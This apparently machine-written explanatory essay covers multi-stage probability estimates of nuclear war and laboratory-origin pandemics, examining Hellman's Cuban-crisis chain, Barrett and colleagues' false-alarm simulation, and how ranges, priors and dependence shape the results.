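# Multi-stage probability estimates of nuclear war and engineered pandemics: how their ranges are made and what they teach for AI risk

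## What a chained estimate is and how it gets a range

Analysts make a chained estimate of a catastrophe's probability by splitting the catastrophe into stages, estimating the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. They use this method when the catastrophe has never occurred, or occurred once under conditions that no longer hold, so its past frequency is not a useful guide. They have applied it to nuclear war, pandemics that start in a laboratory, and catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The result is usually a range, and two ranges that look alike can be produced by quite different methods.

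In an early example from 2008, Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, estimated a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year that nuclear deterrence fails and full-scale war follows. He later explained the calculation to students in Stanford's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of four stages: an event occurs that could set off a crisis over Cuba (6% a year), the event grows into a real crisis (one third), a nuclear weapon is used in the crisis (10% to 50%), and that use escalates to full-scale war (also 10% to 50%). The low values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. The high values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

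A complete sequence of stages like this one is a route. Hellman left out other routes to the same war, such as those that pass through other crises, so he called his whole range, including its upper end, a lower bound on the risk.

### Why the stages multiply

The rule behind the multiplication is the chain rule of probability. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

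Suppose a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occurs in 2% of years, or 200 years out of 10,000. If someone uses a nuclear weapon in 30% of those 200 years, that leaves 60, and if the conflict escalates to full-scale war in 30% of those 60, that leaves 18. The probability of full-scale war in a given year is then 18 in 10,000, or 0.18%, which is 2% × 30% × 30%. Each 30% is a conditional probability, the probability of an event given that another has occurred, because it applies only to the years left after the previous step.

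Hellman told his students in a footnote that multiplying probabilities is sometimes wrong, but is right here because his are conditional. He said the reason was far beyond the scope of the handout, but a simple example shows it. Suppose that, in the same 10,000 years, nobody uses a nuclear weapon outside a Cuban-type crisis. The overall probability of nuclear use is then 60 in 10,000, or 0.6% a year, and so is the probability of a crisis with nuclear use in it. Multiplying the 2% probability of a crisis by this 0.6% would give 0.012%, which is fifty times too low because it counts the rarity of crises twice.

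*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) uses the standard limits on P(A and B), known as the Fréchet bounds, which show how far off a plain product can be. If we know only P(A) and P(B), then P(A and B) can be as high as the smaller of the two and as low as P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative. For 2% and 0.6% the limits are zero and 0.6%, and in the Cuban example the true value is the upper limit.

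The probability of each later stage must be conditioned on all the stages before it, not just the previous one. For example, Hellman thought a first use of nuclear weapons was more likely to end in full-scale war if it happened in a Russian–American confrontation than if it was by terrorists, India or Pakistan. The probability that nuclear use escalates therefore depends on how that use came about, and an analyst can't use a single value for it in every chain.

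### Rates, periods and units

Hellman's 6% a year is a rate, while the three numbers that follow it are probabilities. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define a probability as how likely a single event is, which lies between 0 and 1, and a rate as how often events of some type occur per unit of time, which can exceed 1. A rate multiplied by conditional probabilities is still a rate. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe this as thinning. Triggering events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and only a fraction of them meet each further condition. When several routes lead to the same outcome, their rates add.

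To get from a rate to the probability of at least one event in t years, the formula is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × t).

When rate × t is small, P is nearly equal to it, which is why people use "annual rate" and "annual probability" interchangeably for rare events. Over long periods, P falls well below rate × t. In the illustrative figures of Baum and colleagues, a rate of 0.01 a year gives a probability of about 1% in a year, 9.5% in a decade and 63% in a century, where simple addition would have given 100%. Hellman's 0.02% to 0.5% a year becomes 1.5% to about one third over the 78-year life of an American newborn. The conversion narrows the range a little because P grows more slowly as it approaches 100%. The high end is 25 times the low end in the annual figures and about 21 times in the lifetime ones.

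The formula assumes a constant rate, though nobody believes that the risk of nuclear war is constant. In a later book chapter, Hellman judged that the worst month of the 1962 missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk of the previous 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. That month's risk was therefore around eighty times the average. He kept the constant rate anyway, because no one knows when the next such month will come. Over a long period, a constant rate works if it matches the true average, because only the accumulated risk matters. For next year alone, it may be far too high or far too low.

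Units cause more trouble than the exponential does. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used two sets of accident records to estimate the risk that work on a new, transmissible influenza virus starts a pandemic. One set gave 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, and the other gave 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year. These ranges cannot be compared without knowing how many full-time workers a laboratory has. The per-worker figure is about five times higher, but for a laboratory with five such workers, it would imply a risk about twenty-five times the per-laboratory figure.

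According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working, as of 2017, on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each carried the risk of 0.01% to 0.1% a year, the group would carry 0.14% to 1.4% a year, and 13% to 75% over a century at that level of activity. The low end of the same estimate can therefore be given as 0.01% or 13%, depending on whether it covers one laboratory for a year or all 14 for a century.

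An annual probability must also specify the place and causes it covers. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* begins with an annual probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this kind starts a global pandemic. It doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year for accidents and misuse worldwide.

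Two estimates can be compared only if they are also for the same outcome. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next 100 years. Dividing by 100 gives about 0.03% a year, which falls inside the range of 0.016% to 0.8%. This doesn't show that the estimates agree, because Ord's is for an existential catastrophe and the range is for any pandemic that starts from this research, including one that kills far fewer people.

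### Where a range comes from

Hellman gets his range by endpoint multiplication, which multiplies all the low values together for the lower bound and all the high values together for the upper bound. If the true value of every stage lies within its bounds, the true product lies within the range. The method assigns no probability to the range or any part of it, so it gives no reason to think the middle likelier than the ends. The range also leaves out uncertainty about any stage entered as a single number, like Hellman's 6%. Baum and colleagues suggest two ways to read such bounds. They can be a claim about frequency, such as that crises that go nuclear escalate to full-scale war between 10% and 50% of the time. They can also be a way to explore how the answer changes with the inputs, which requires much less confidence in the numbers.

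A simulated interval starts from a distribution for each stage instead of a pair of bounds. A computer draws one value per stage, multiplies them, records the product and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then reports a range of the products, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats distributions as necessary for this purpose, since a computer can't sample from bounds alone. Barrett and colleagues ran 10,000 draws for a war that begins with a false alarm and got 0.02% to 7% a year. That interval contains 90% of the draws, and it represents 90% of the analysts' own probability if the model and the distributions are right.

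A toy example shows the effect of this choice. A basement with two pumps floods in a given year only if a heavy storm comes, the main pump fails during the storm, and the backup fails too. The owner thinks each event has a probability between 10% and 50%, given the events before it. Endpoint multiplication gives a range from 0.1³ = 0.1% to 0.5³ = 12.5%.

For the simulation, let each stage follow a distribution that spreads its weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10–20% is as likely as 20–40%, and let the computer draw the stages independently. One draw might be 15%, 40% and 22%, with a product of 1.3%. This case is simple enough to solve exactly:

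| Range for the flooded basement | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint multiplication | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Simulated, 1st to 99th percentile | 0.19% | 6.7% |
| Simulated, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.29% | 4.3% |

The owner's bounds are the same in every row. The top of the endpoint range is 125 times the bottom, while the top of the 90% interval is about 15 times the bottom. Only about one draw in 2,250 gives a product above 10%, because all three stages have to come out near their maximum together. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that multiplying endpoints overstates the uncertainty, because several outliers at once are rarer than any one of them. That objection is fair if the reader takes the ends as plausible limits, but less so if the ends only show what the bounds allow. It also doesn't apply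 when only one stage has a range, because there is no second range to multiply it by. Lipsitch and Inglesby, for example, used a fixed rate of infections among laboratory staff and a range of 5% to 60% for the chance of global spread.

The simulation also has a weakness, because its result depends on the shape of the distributions, which the bounds don't determine. The mean probability of a flood is 1.5% with logarithmic distributions and 2.7% with flat distributions over the same 10% to 50% range.

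Another kind of range comes from asking several people, or running several models, and reporting the lowest and highest answers. It may not contain the truth, since all the answers may share a mistake, but it can reveal uncertainty that no single analyst's range shows. For example, the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave per laboratory-year spans a factor of ten. After they published, the virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data and, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, estimated one laboratory-made pandemic every 33 billion years, because he factored in his own laboratory's special precautions. Beard and colleagues put the two results more than seven orders of magnitude apart, although both came from the same simple chain.

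### Two kinds of dependence

The simulated basement rested on independent draws, and the word "independent" hides two separate questions.

Event dependence means that one stage happening makes another more or less likely. For example, the storm that floods the basement may also cut the power, which stops both pumps. This dependence exists whatever the owner believes. Properly conditional probabilities account for it. For the pump, that means using its failure rate *in a heavy storm*, which already includes power cuts, rather than its failure rate on dry days.

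Shared uncertainty means that if the estimate for one stage is wrong, the estimate for another is likely to be wrong in the same direction. Say the pumps run on separate batteries and neither failure affects the other, but the owner took both failure figures from the same maker's brochure. If the brochure exaggerates the pumps' reliability, both figures are too low. Making each estimate conditional on the right things doesn't fix this, because the estimates can still be wrong in the same direction.

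Nuclear engineers call this the "state-of-knowledge correlation". The NRC gives the example of two valves whose failure probabilities come from the same data, and its remedy is to draw one value per simulation run and use it for both. Its guidance distinguishes this from common-cause failure, where one cause disables several components, and warns that allowing for one does not allow for the other. Simulations that ignore shared uncertainty tend to produce ranges that are too narrow. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) raises the same concern about assuming independence between uncertain inputs. Barrett and colleagues mostly assumed that their inputs were uncorrelated.

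### Acting on the worst value

Much of this matters little to someone who acts on the average. The NRC generally compares the mean risk with its limits, and for the basement, under the logarithmic distributions, the mean is 1.5% whichever percentiles the owner reports. How the range is made matters more to someone who plans for its worst value, as under maxmin expected utility, a rule that judges each option by its expected value under the least favourable probability in a given set. With the same beliefs about storms and pumps, that person prepares for 12.5% after endpoint multiplication but 4.3% after a simulation, or 6.7% if the analyst reports the 99th percentile instead of the 95th. With a panel of experts, the worst value is the highest estimate any member gives, so adding an expert can raise it but not lower it.

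## Setting stage bounds from historical counts and testimony: Hellman's estimate for nuclear war

For his range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, Hellman counted past events to estimate how often a crisis over Cuba breaks out, and used officials' recollections of 1962 to judge how likely such a crisis is to end in nuclear war. The calculation appeared in March 2008 as an appendix to *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, where he wrote that nobody had done a risk analysis of deterrence before. He worked alone and considered only crises over Cuba because an in-depth analysis would have needed a large team with expertise in several fields.

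### How often a crisis over Cuba occurs

Hellman started his count in 1960 because he thought the two sides had too few weapons before then for the strategy to count as deterrence. In his Stanford University handout, he lists three events in the 50 years to 2010 that could have set off a crisis over Cuba. The United States began to place missiles in Turkey in 1961, which led to the crisis of 1962. In the 1980s, President Reagan threatened to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, which would have gone back on a key American concession from the 1962 settlement. In the 2000s, the United States planned a missile defence system in eastern Europe, and Russia objected strongly. Three events in 50 years give a rate of 6% a year, and because one of the three led to a crisis, the estimated probability that such an event leads to a crisis is one third.

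Hellman considered adjusting the one-third figure. Leaders may have learned from the 1962 crisis, which would make the figure too high, but the two later provocations suggested that they hadn't learned enough. He treated these considerations as cancelling out and left the figure unchanged.

The number of provocations cancels out, because 3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50. If Hellman had found six, he would have multiplied 12% by one sixth and still got 2% a year. This is reassuring, since people could argue for a long time about which events "could have" led to a crisis. It also means that splitting the crisis rate into two stages added no information to the total. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman merged the two stages into a single rate of major crises, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias.

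The 2% therefore rests on one crisis. If crises arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 5% at a true rate of 0.1% a year, and the chance of no more than one is also about 5% at a rate of 9.5% a year. The count alone can't rule out any rate between these two, which differ almost a hundredfold.

Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (NRC is the National Research Council), used the Concorde airliner to show how useful larger counts can be. Before its only fatal crash, in 2000, Concorde had 57 tyre failures in 83,941 flight cycles, and six of those failures pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have used these figures to estimate the first two stages of the crash fairly well before any Concorde had crashed. The corresponding counts for Cuba are only three and one.

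Hellman used a single value of 2%, but he allowed that someone could argue for 1% or 4% and thought neither would change his conclusion much. The 4% corresponds to two crises in 50 years, and a second one nearly happened a few months after he published. In July 2008, elements of the Russian military threatened to base bombers in Cuba in response to the missile defence plan. General Norton Schwartz, the nominee to head the US Air Force, told the Senate that this would cross a red line. Russia did not carry out the threat.

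### What the participants in 1962 believed

No count is available for the next stage, the use of a nuclear weapon once a crisis has begun. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises since 1945, so forecasters lack the data that they normally use to calibrate themselves. Hellman turned to what he called a crude form of expert elicitation, and collected the views of four people who took part in the 1962 crisis:

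- President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen.
- Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered fearing that he might not live to see another Saturday night. He gave no number.
- McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds of war at about 1%.
- Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled in 1987 that he and some others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

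Hellman thought these statements supported a range of 1% to 50%. He then raised the low end to 10%, a figure none of the four had given.

The four are not independent witnesses, since they were the president and his advisers and shared the same blind spots. It is also unclear what they meant by "war". They may have meant a conventional war between the superpowers, which would be likelier than nuclear use, or a full-scale nuclear war, which would be less likely. Hellman wrote in a footnote that he expected these two possible misreadings to roughly balance.

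The crisis's peaceful end is only weak evidence about whose estimate was right. Peace was 99% likely if Bundy was right and 50% likely if Kennedy's higher figure was right, so someone who found the two equally credible beforehand should afterwards favour Bundy's estimate by only about two to one.

Accounts of the range Hellman used in 2008 differ. In his later chapter, Hellman recalled it as 1% to 50%, but Blackman (2009), in the Stanford article *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think*, listed it as 10% to 50%, and Hellman's handout gives the same figures. Starting the range at 1% would have made the low end of the published total 0.002% instead of 0.02%, unless he had treated escalation to full-scale war as certain. In the chapter, he was probably remembering the spread of the testimony.

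### The weapons that Kennedy's advisers didn't know about

Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's judgments because they, like everyone else in Washington, did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion. Americans learned of the battlefield weapons in 1992 and of the torpedoes in 2002. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force one of the submarines to the surface. A crew member later recalled that the captain mistook them for real ones, believed that a world war might have started and ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo, before someone calmed him down.

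These are good reasons to think that 1% was too low. But Kennedy didn't know about the weapons either, as Hellman acknowledges, so the same argument should raise Kennedy's estimate too. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a witness judged the known dangers correctly at p, and that the hidden weapons added an independent chance h of nuclear use. The corrected probability is

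1 − (1 − p)(1 − h).

h has to be about 9% to raise Bundy's 1% to 10%. The same h raises Kennedy's even odds only to about 55%. Correcting only the low end was therefore inconsistent, but correcting the top of the range too would have changed it little.

Whether the hidden weapons added 9% is harder to judge. For the torpedo alone, Hellman later thought something like 25% was reasonable. He supposed that two officers had to agree to fire and each had an independent 50% chance of wanting to, since one of the two had wanted to. But the men were in the same overheated submarine, under the same explosions, so their decisions were hardly independent. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that both agreed could be anything from zero to 50%. In some accounts, two of three officers were in favour, which gives 30% by the same method. Hellman cautioned that the need for unanimity was an assumption that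 someone should examine carefully.

The battlefield weapons mattered only if the United States invaded. A 10% chance of invasion and a 90% chance that the invaders met nuclear fire would give the 9%. Neither number looks too high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, and an alternative version of Kennedy's television address announced air strikes. McNamara later said that an invasion would "almost surely" have met nuclear fire. However, the Soviet forces had not fitted the warheads to the weapons, though they kept them within easy reach. Hellman also accepts some historians' view that the Soviet commander in Cuba was able to use the weapons but not authorized to, which other authors dispute. Lack of authority might not have prevented their use, because Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without the permission they needed.

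Leaders on both sides also showed restraint. The Soviet leadership considered letting its commander use the battlefield weapons against a landing, then sent him orders that barred any nuclear use. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a spy plane, but he held back when one did. Hellman mentions these decisions but doesn't lower any estimate because of them. So the hidden weapons justify raising Bundy's figure, perhaps by a lot, but they don't show that it should be 10%.

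Because the estimate is for a future crisis, it also depends on what has changed since 1962. Nuclear weapons have better safeguards now, though Hellman expected commanders to press for removing those safeguards in a serious crisis. Kennedy had almost a week to think in secret, partly because newspapers agreed to hold the story, and a president today might not get that long. George Ball, one of Kennedy's advisers, said years later that if they had chosen a course in the first 48 hours, they would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one. Hellman suspected that a deeper analysis would find the odds little changed since 1962.

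### Escalation to full-scale war

For the last stage, escalation from a first nuclear use to full-scale war, Hellman again used 10% to 50%. He had no data for it, and said that the figure depended more on how people behave in a crisis than on the details of 1962. He also argued that the stage could be left out, because Kennedy ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. This suggests that Kennedy feared a full-scale nuclear war, in which case Kennedy's odds already include escalation. Hellman kept the extra stage "to avoid being seen as alarmist", and it lowered his range from 0.2–1% a year to 0.02–0.5%.

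In his later chapter, Hellman suggested using war games to estimate the probability of stages that have never occurred. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a game that had ended in global nuclear war. Games that end this way could at least be counted, although people may escalate more readily when nobody can die.

The table shows the total for each of Hellman's crisis rates, with and without Bundy's 1% as the low value for nuclear use. The probability of escalation is 10% to 50% in every case.

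| Rate of Cuban crises | Nuclear use 10–50%, as published | Nuclear use 1–50%, with Bundy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.01% to 0.25% | 0.001% to 0.25% |
| 2% a year | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.002% to 0.5% |
| 4% a year | 0.04% to 1% | 0.004% to 1% |

Keeping Bundy's estimate lowers the bottom of the range tenfold and leaves the top unchanged. Changing the crisis rate moves both ends by a factor of two. If the analyst accepts all these values as possible, the range runs from 0.001% to 1%, and its top is 1,000 times its bottom instead of 25 times.

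If Bundy instead meant full-scale nuclear war, as Kennedy did, the escalation stage drops out and the testimony gives a range from 2% × 1% = 0.02% to 2% × 50% = 1%. The low end matches the one Hellman published, because his two low values of 10% multiply to Bundy's 1%. On this reading, Hellman allowed for Bundy's view but discounted Kennedy's even odds.

The last two stages together imply that a Cuban-type crisis has a 1% to 25% chance of ending in full-scale war. Hellman (2022) put that chance above 10%, reasoning that humanity would probably not survive ten crises as severe as the one in 1962. The chance of getting through ten crises without such a war is about 90% if the risk per crisis is 1%, 35% if it is 10%, and 6% if it is 25%. By 2022, Hellman had evidently given up the lower part of his 2008 range.

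### Two meanings of "lower bound"

Hellman called the whole range "only a lower bound", meaning that the total risk must be at least as high as the true rate for Cuba, whatever that is. The total also includes wars that could start in other ways, such as over Georgia or after an act of nuclear terrorism.

The low end of the range, 0.02%, is a lower bound in the more usual sense, the smallest rate that Hellman's stage values give for the Cuban route.

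The total risk of nuclear war could be higher than 0.5%, because Hellman left out every route except the Cuban one. It could also be lower, because the true rate for the Cuban route may be near 0.02% and the other routes may add little. The calculation's only lower bound for the total is 0.02%, and even that could be too high if Hellman overestimated the probability of a Cuban stage and the omitted routes are too small to make up the difference.

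Blackman reported Hellman's result as a risk of "at least 10 percent" that a child born today will die early because of nuclear war. That figure fits the middle of Hellman's lifetime range for full-scale war rather than the low end, which is 1.5%. A rate of 0.1% a year comes to about 7.5% over 78 years, and Hellman rounds figures of that size to 10% in his handout. The 10% would then come from the middle of the range for Cuba, with "at least" referring to the routes to war that the range leaves out.

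In his later chapter, Hellman used "lower bound" in the usual sense, but applied it to all routes to nuclear war together. He put the likely lower bound at 0.1% a year and settled on an estimate of about 1% a year.

### The charge of selected evidence

Beard and colleagues write that Hellman "openly cherry picks evidence" so as not to appear alarmist. That charge fits the escalation stage, which lowered his estimate and which he added despite having a reason to think that Kennedy's odds already covered it. But he also raised the estimate, contrary to the charge, by setting aside the optimism of Bundy and Dillon. He disclosed these choices, so readers can undo them, as in the table.

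Hellman had answered critics in general terms in the Stanford University handout, years before Beard and colleagues wrote. He argued that someone who rejects his 6%, or his 10% to 50%, can say why and bring other evidence, whereas people who argue without numbers can only contradict each other. He also cited George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at MIT, who holds that reviewers should correct the errors in a first analysis rather than reject it because of them. In his later chapter, Hellman stopped choosing conservative values to avoid alarm, the practice that Beard and colleagues object to. He wrote that he now aimed for accuracy and preferred distributions obtained from experts to simple intervals.

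Hellman also answered that critics should first ask whether the disagreement is large enough to change his conclusion that the risk is unacceptable. One of his comparisons was with a modern nuclear power plant, which is designed to fail catastrophically at most once in a million years, or 0.0001% a year. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.001%, is ten times that. But he also guessed that the vast majority of people would reject a risk of nuclear war above 0.01% a year, and that many would want it lower still. The published low end of 0.02% is above that limit, but using Bundy's 1% lowers it to 0.002%, which is below the limit. Someone who holds to 0.01% would therefore find the whole range for Cuba unacceptable if they discount Bundy's figure, but only part of it if they use his figure.

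## Simulating uncertain stages: a US–Russia war started by a false alarm

Five years after Hellman's estimate, Barrett and colleagues reused his count of crises, but they put a probability distribution on nearly every stage and used a computer to combine the distributions. They estimated only the probability of inadvertent war, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches its missiles in what it believes is retaliation. Their total excludes deliberate first strikes and launches that no leader ordered.

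### From a sensor reading to a leader's decision

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) runs the American warning system. Its satellites detect the hot gases of a missile launch, and its radars detect missiles in flight. If one type of sensor reports a possible attack (a low-level alarm), duty officers hold a Missile Display Conference to check it, and nearly all alarms end there. If another type of sensor confirms the report (a mid-level alarm), more senior officers join a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the threat, it calls a Missile Attack Conference (a leader-level alarm), and the president has to decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt a coordinated response.

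Real alarms have not always followed this scheme. On 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed submarine missiles heading for the United States. About 100 B-52 crews were ordered to start their engines, and the duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) reports that they called off the alert after just over three minutes. NORAD had no sign of an attack, and the command posts were receiving different information. A failed chip had been putting random digits in the "missiles detected" field of routine test messages, where there should have been a zero. The alarm reached the middle level although no sensor had detected anything. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* points out that requiring two types of sensor to agree can't screen out a fault that arises outside both.

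The fault tree has the mistaken launch at the top and an OR gate beneath it, which joins a branch for calm periods to a branch for crises. In calm periods, a launch requires a mid-level false alarm AND its promotion to leader level AND a decision to launch. The crisis branch has the same three stages, but low-level alarms can also enter it if officers can't show that they are false before the time to decide runs out. In symbols, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is roughly

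M × q₁ × d₁ + c × (M + U) × q₂ × d₂.

M is the number of mid-level false alarms a year in the two countries together, and c is the fraction of the time they are in crisis. U is the number of low-level alarms a year that would stay unresolved for too long. The probabilities of promotion (q) and a decision to launch (d) have separate values for calm (1) and crisis (2).

A warning needs less confirmation in a crisis because the authors assume that both countries then accept one from a single type of sensor. They rely partly on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, the tension itself counts as one of the two.

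The share of low-level alarms that stay unresolved depends on how long leaders have to decide. If they have w minutes and officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the probability that an alarm outlasts the decision time is exp(−w/y). The central value for y is 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders who fear land-based missiles from the United States have about 16 minutes in a crisis, so 1% of alarms would last too long. If they fear a missile from a submarine near their coast, they have a minute at most, and if they have 20 seconds, 91% of alarms would last too long.

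The model also includes nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country, but this has little effect on the result. In the main case, the median rate of leader-level alarms is 0.06% a year from terrorism and 1% a year from ordinary false alarms.

### What goes into a run

For the yearly probability of a crisis, Barrett and colleagues use a triangular distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls, both in straight lines. The lowest value is 0, to allow for the possibility that such crises can no longer happen. The most likely value is Hellman's 2%, and the highest is 6%, which counts all three of his provocations as crises. The mean is 2.7%.

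In the simulation, a crisis is equally likely to last any length of time from 13 to 30 days. Both limits come from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders reached a settlement 13 days after they learned of the missiles, and American forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days. Multiplying the mean yearly probability of a crisis by its mean length gives about 14 hours of crisis in an average year, or 0.16% of the time.

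The alarm counts come from NORAD and cover 1977 to 1983. Low-level alarms ranged from 43 to 255 a year and averaged 143. There were two mid-level alarms in each of three years and none in the other four. Each run of the simulation randomly draws one of the seven yearly counts of low-level alarms, along with a mid-level alarm rate that is zero with probability 4/7 and two a year with probability 3/7.

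That last choice confuses variation from year to year with uncertainty about the average. Six alarms in seven years suggest a rate of about 0.86 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 if alarms arrive at random. The long-run rate can't be zero, because the alarms happened, but most runs use zero. This leaves terrorism as the only contributor in the calm branch and lowers the bottom of the simulated interval.

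The computer makes 10,000 runs. One of them might draw a 3% chance of a crisis lasting 20 days, 149 low-level alarms a year in each country with 30% of them unresolved, no mid-level alarms, a 10% chance of promotion and a 40% chance of launch. The crisis branch then gives

0.03 × 20/365 × (2 × 149 × 0.3) × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.006,

or 0.6% a year, and the calm branch adds nothing.

With average inputs, a crisis of about three weeks produces about 17 low-level alarms across the two countries, five or six of which are still unresolved when the decision time runs out. Ordinary mid-level alarms occur only about once in every ten crises. So the crisis branch depends almost entirely on the assumption that people would treat an unresolved alarm from one type of sensor as seriously as a confirmed one. That assumption comes from earlier models. One of them, *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and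 Sennott, 1986), used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No leader has ever launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, so the observed frequency is zero. Because entering zero would make the whole product zero, Barrett and colleagues use a rule from Bailey's *Estimation from Zero-Failure Data* (1997). Bailey found that only analysts of explosives testing were using the rule at the time.

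The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence comes in. After n cases in which the event could have happened but didn't, Bayes' rule turns this into the density that Barrett and colleagues give as

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

Its mean is 1/(n + 2). After 98 uneventful cases, the estimate is 1 in 100. After none, it is 1 in 2.

A more general version of the rule shows where the 2 comes from. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a family of priors that each act like *a* + *b* imaginary cases, with the event happening in *a* of them. After *n* real cases without an event, the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, so the 2 stands for two imaginary cases, with the event happening in one of them.

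The prior matters most when n, the number of real cases, is small, and for the launch decision n is at most 1. The online *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013) sets n to 1 for calm periods. The one case is from 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a possible missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. The prior adds two imaginary cases, one of them a launch, so the mean probability of a launch is 1/3. For crises, the supplement lists no applicable case, so n is 0 and the mean of 1/2 comes entirely from the prior.

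Promotion to leader level has a much larger n because it includes every mid-level alarm since about 1975, when the present systems came into use. At two a year for 37 years, that makes 74. The table compares the uniform prior with three alternatives, including the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for people who want to assume as little as possible.

| Prior | Mean with no cases (launch in a crisis) | Mean after 1 case (launch in calm) | Mean after 74 cases (promotion) |
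|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 1 event in 2 cases | 50% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Jeffreys: half an event in 1 case | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1 event in 10 cases | 10% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 1 event in 100 cases | 1% | 1% | 0.6% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about two after 74 cases but more than 30 after one case, and the record gives no reason to prefer any of them.

Winkler and colleagues object to using priors such as the uniform and Jeffreys for events that have never happened. These priors put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which few people believe about a rare event, and they also differ from one another. Winkler and colleagues want the analyst to use a prior that reflects what people know and believe instead.

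A candid prior is less obvious here. If the probability that a leader would launch after a serious false alarm in a crisis is given a uniform prior, there is an even chance that it exceeds 50%. The case for a high figure is that the leader would have minutes to decide, would already expect an attack, and might lose the missiles by waiting. Borning adds that officers would be less ready to blame the computer during a crisis. But both countries keep some forces that could survive a first strike, so a leader can wait and still retaliate. The probability also has to allow for a country having no policy of launching on warning, because the authors account for that uncertainty at this stage. They concede that the weaknesses of their method may be most obvious here, and that it suits a range better than a single best estimate.

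### The two sets of results

The authors ran two versions of the model: "Danger Calm", their base case, which includes the possibility of a launch in calm periods, and "Safe Calm", which excludes it. All figures are probabilities per year, mostly given to one significant digit.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
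| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The mean is well above the median in both columns because a minority of runs give very high values. Assuming that no launches happen in calm periods halves the mean, cuts the median by two thirds and lowers the bottom of the interval by a factor of 20, but barely changes the top. The bottom falls furthest because a run with a very low chance of a crisis then has no other source of risk.

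In the base case, about half of the mean risk comes from crises, which take up only 0.16% of the time. Dividing the 1% risk from crises by the 2.7% mean chance of a crisis gives nearly 0.4 mistaken launches per crisis, though rounding in the published mean allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6. On these inputs, false alarms alone would make a crisis roughly as dangerous as Kennedy thought the 1962 crisis was from all causes. That seems high, and it results largely from the prior for the launch decision.

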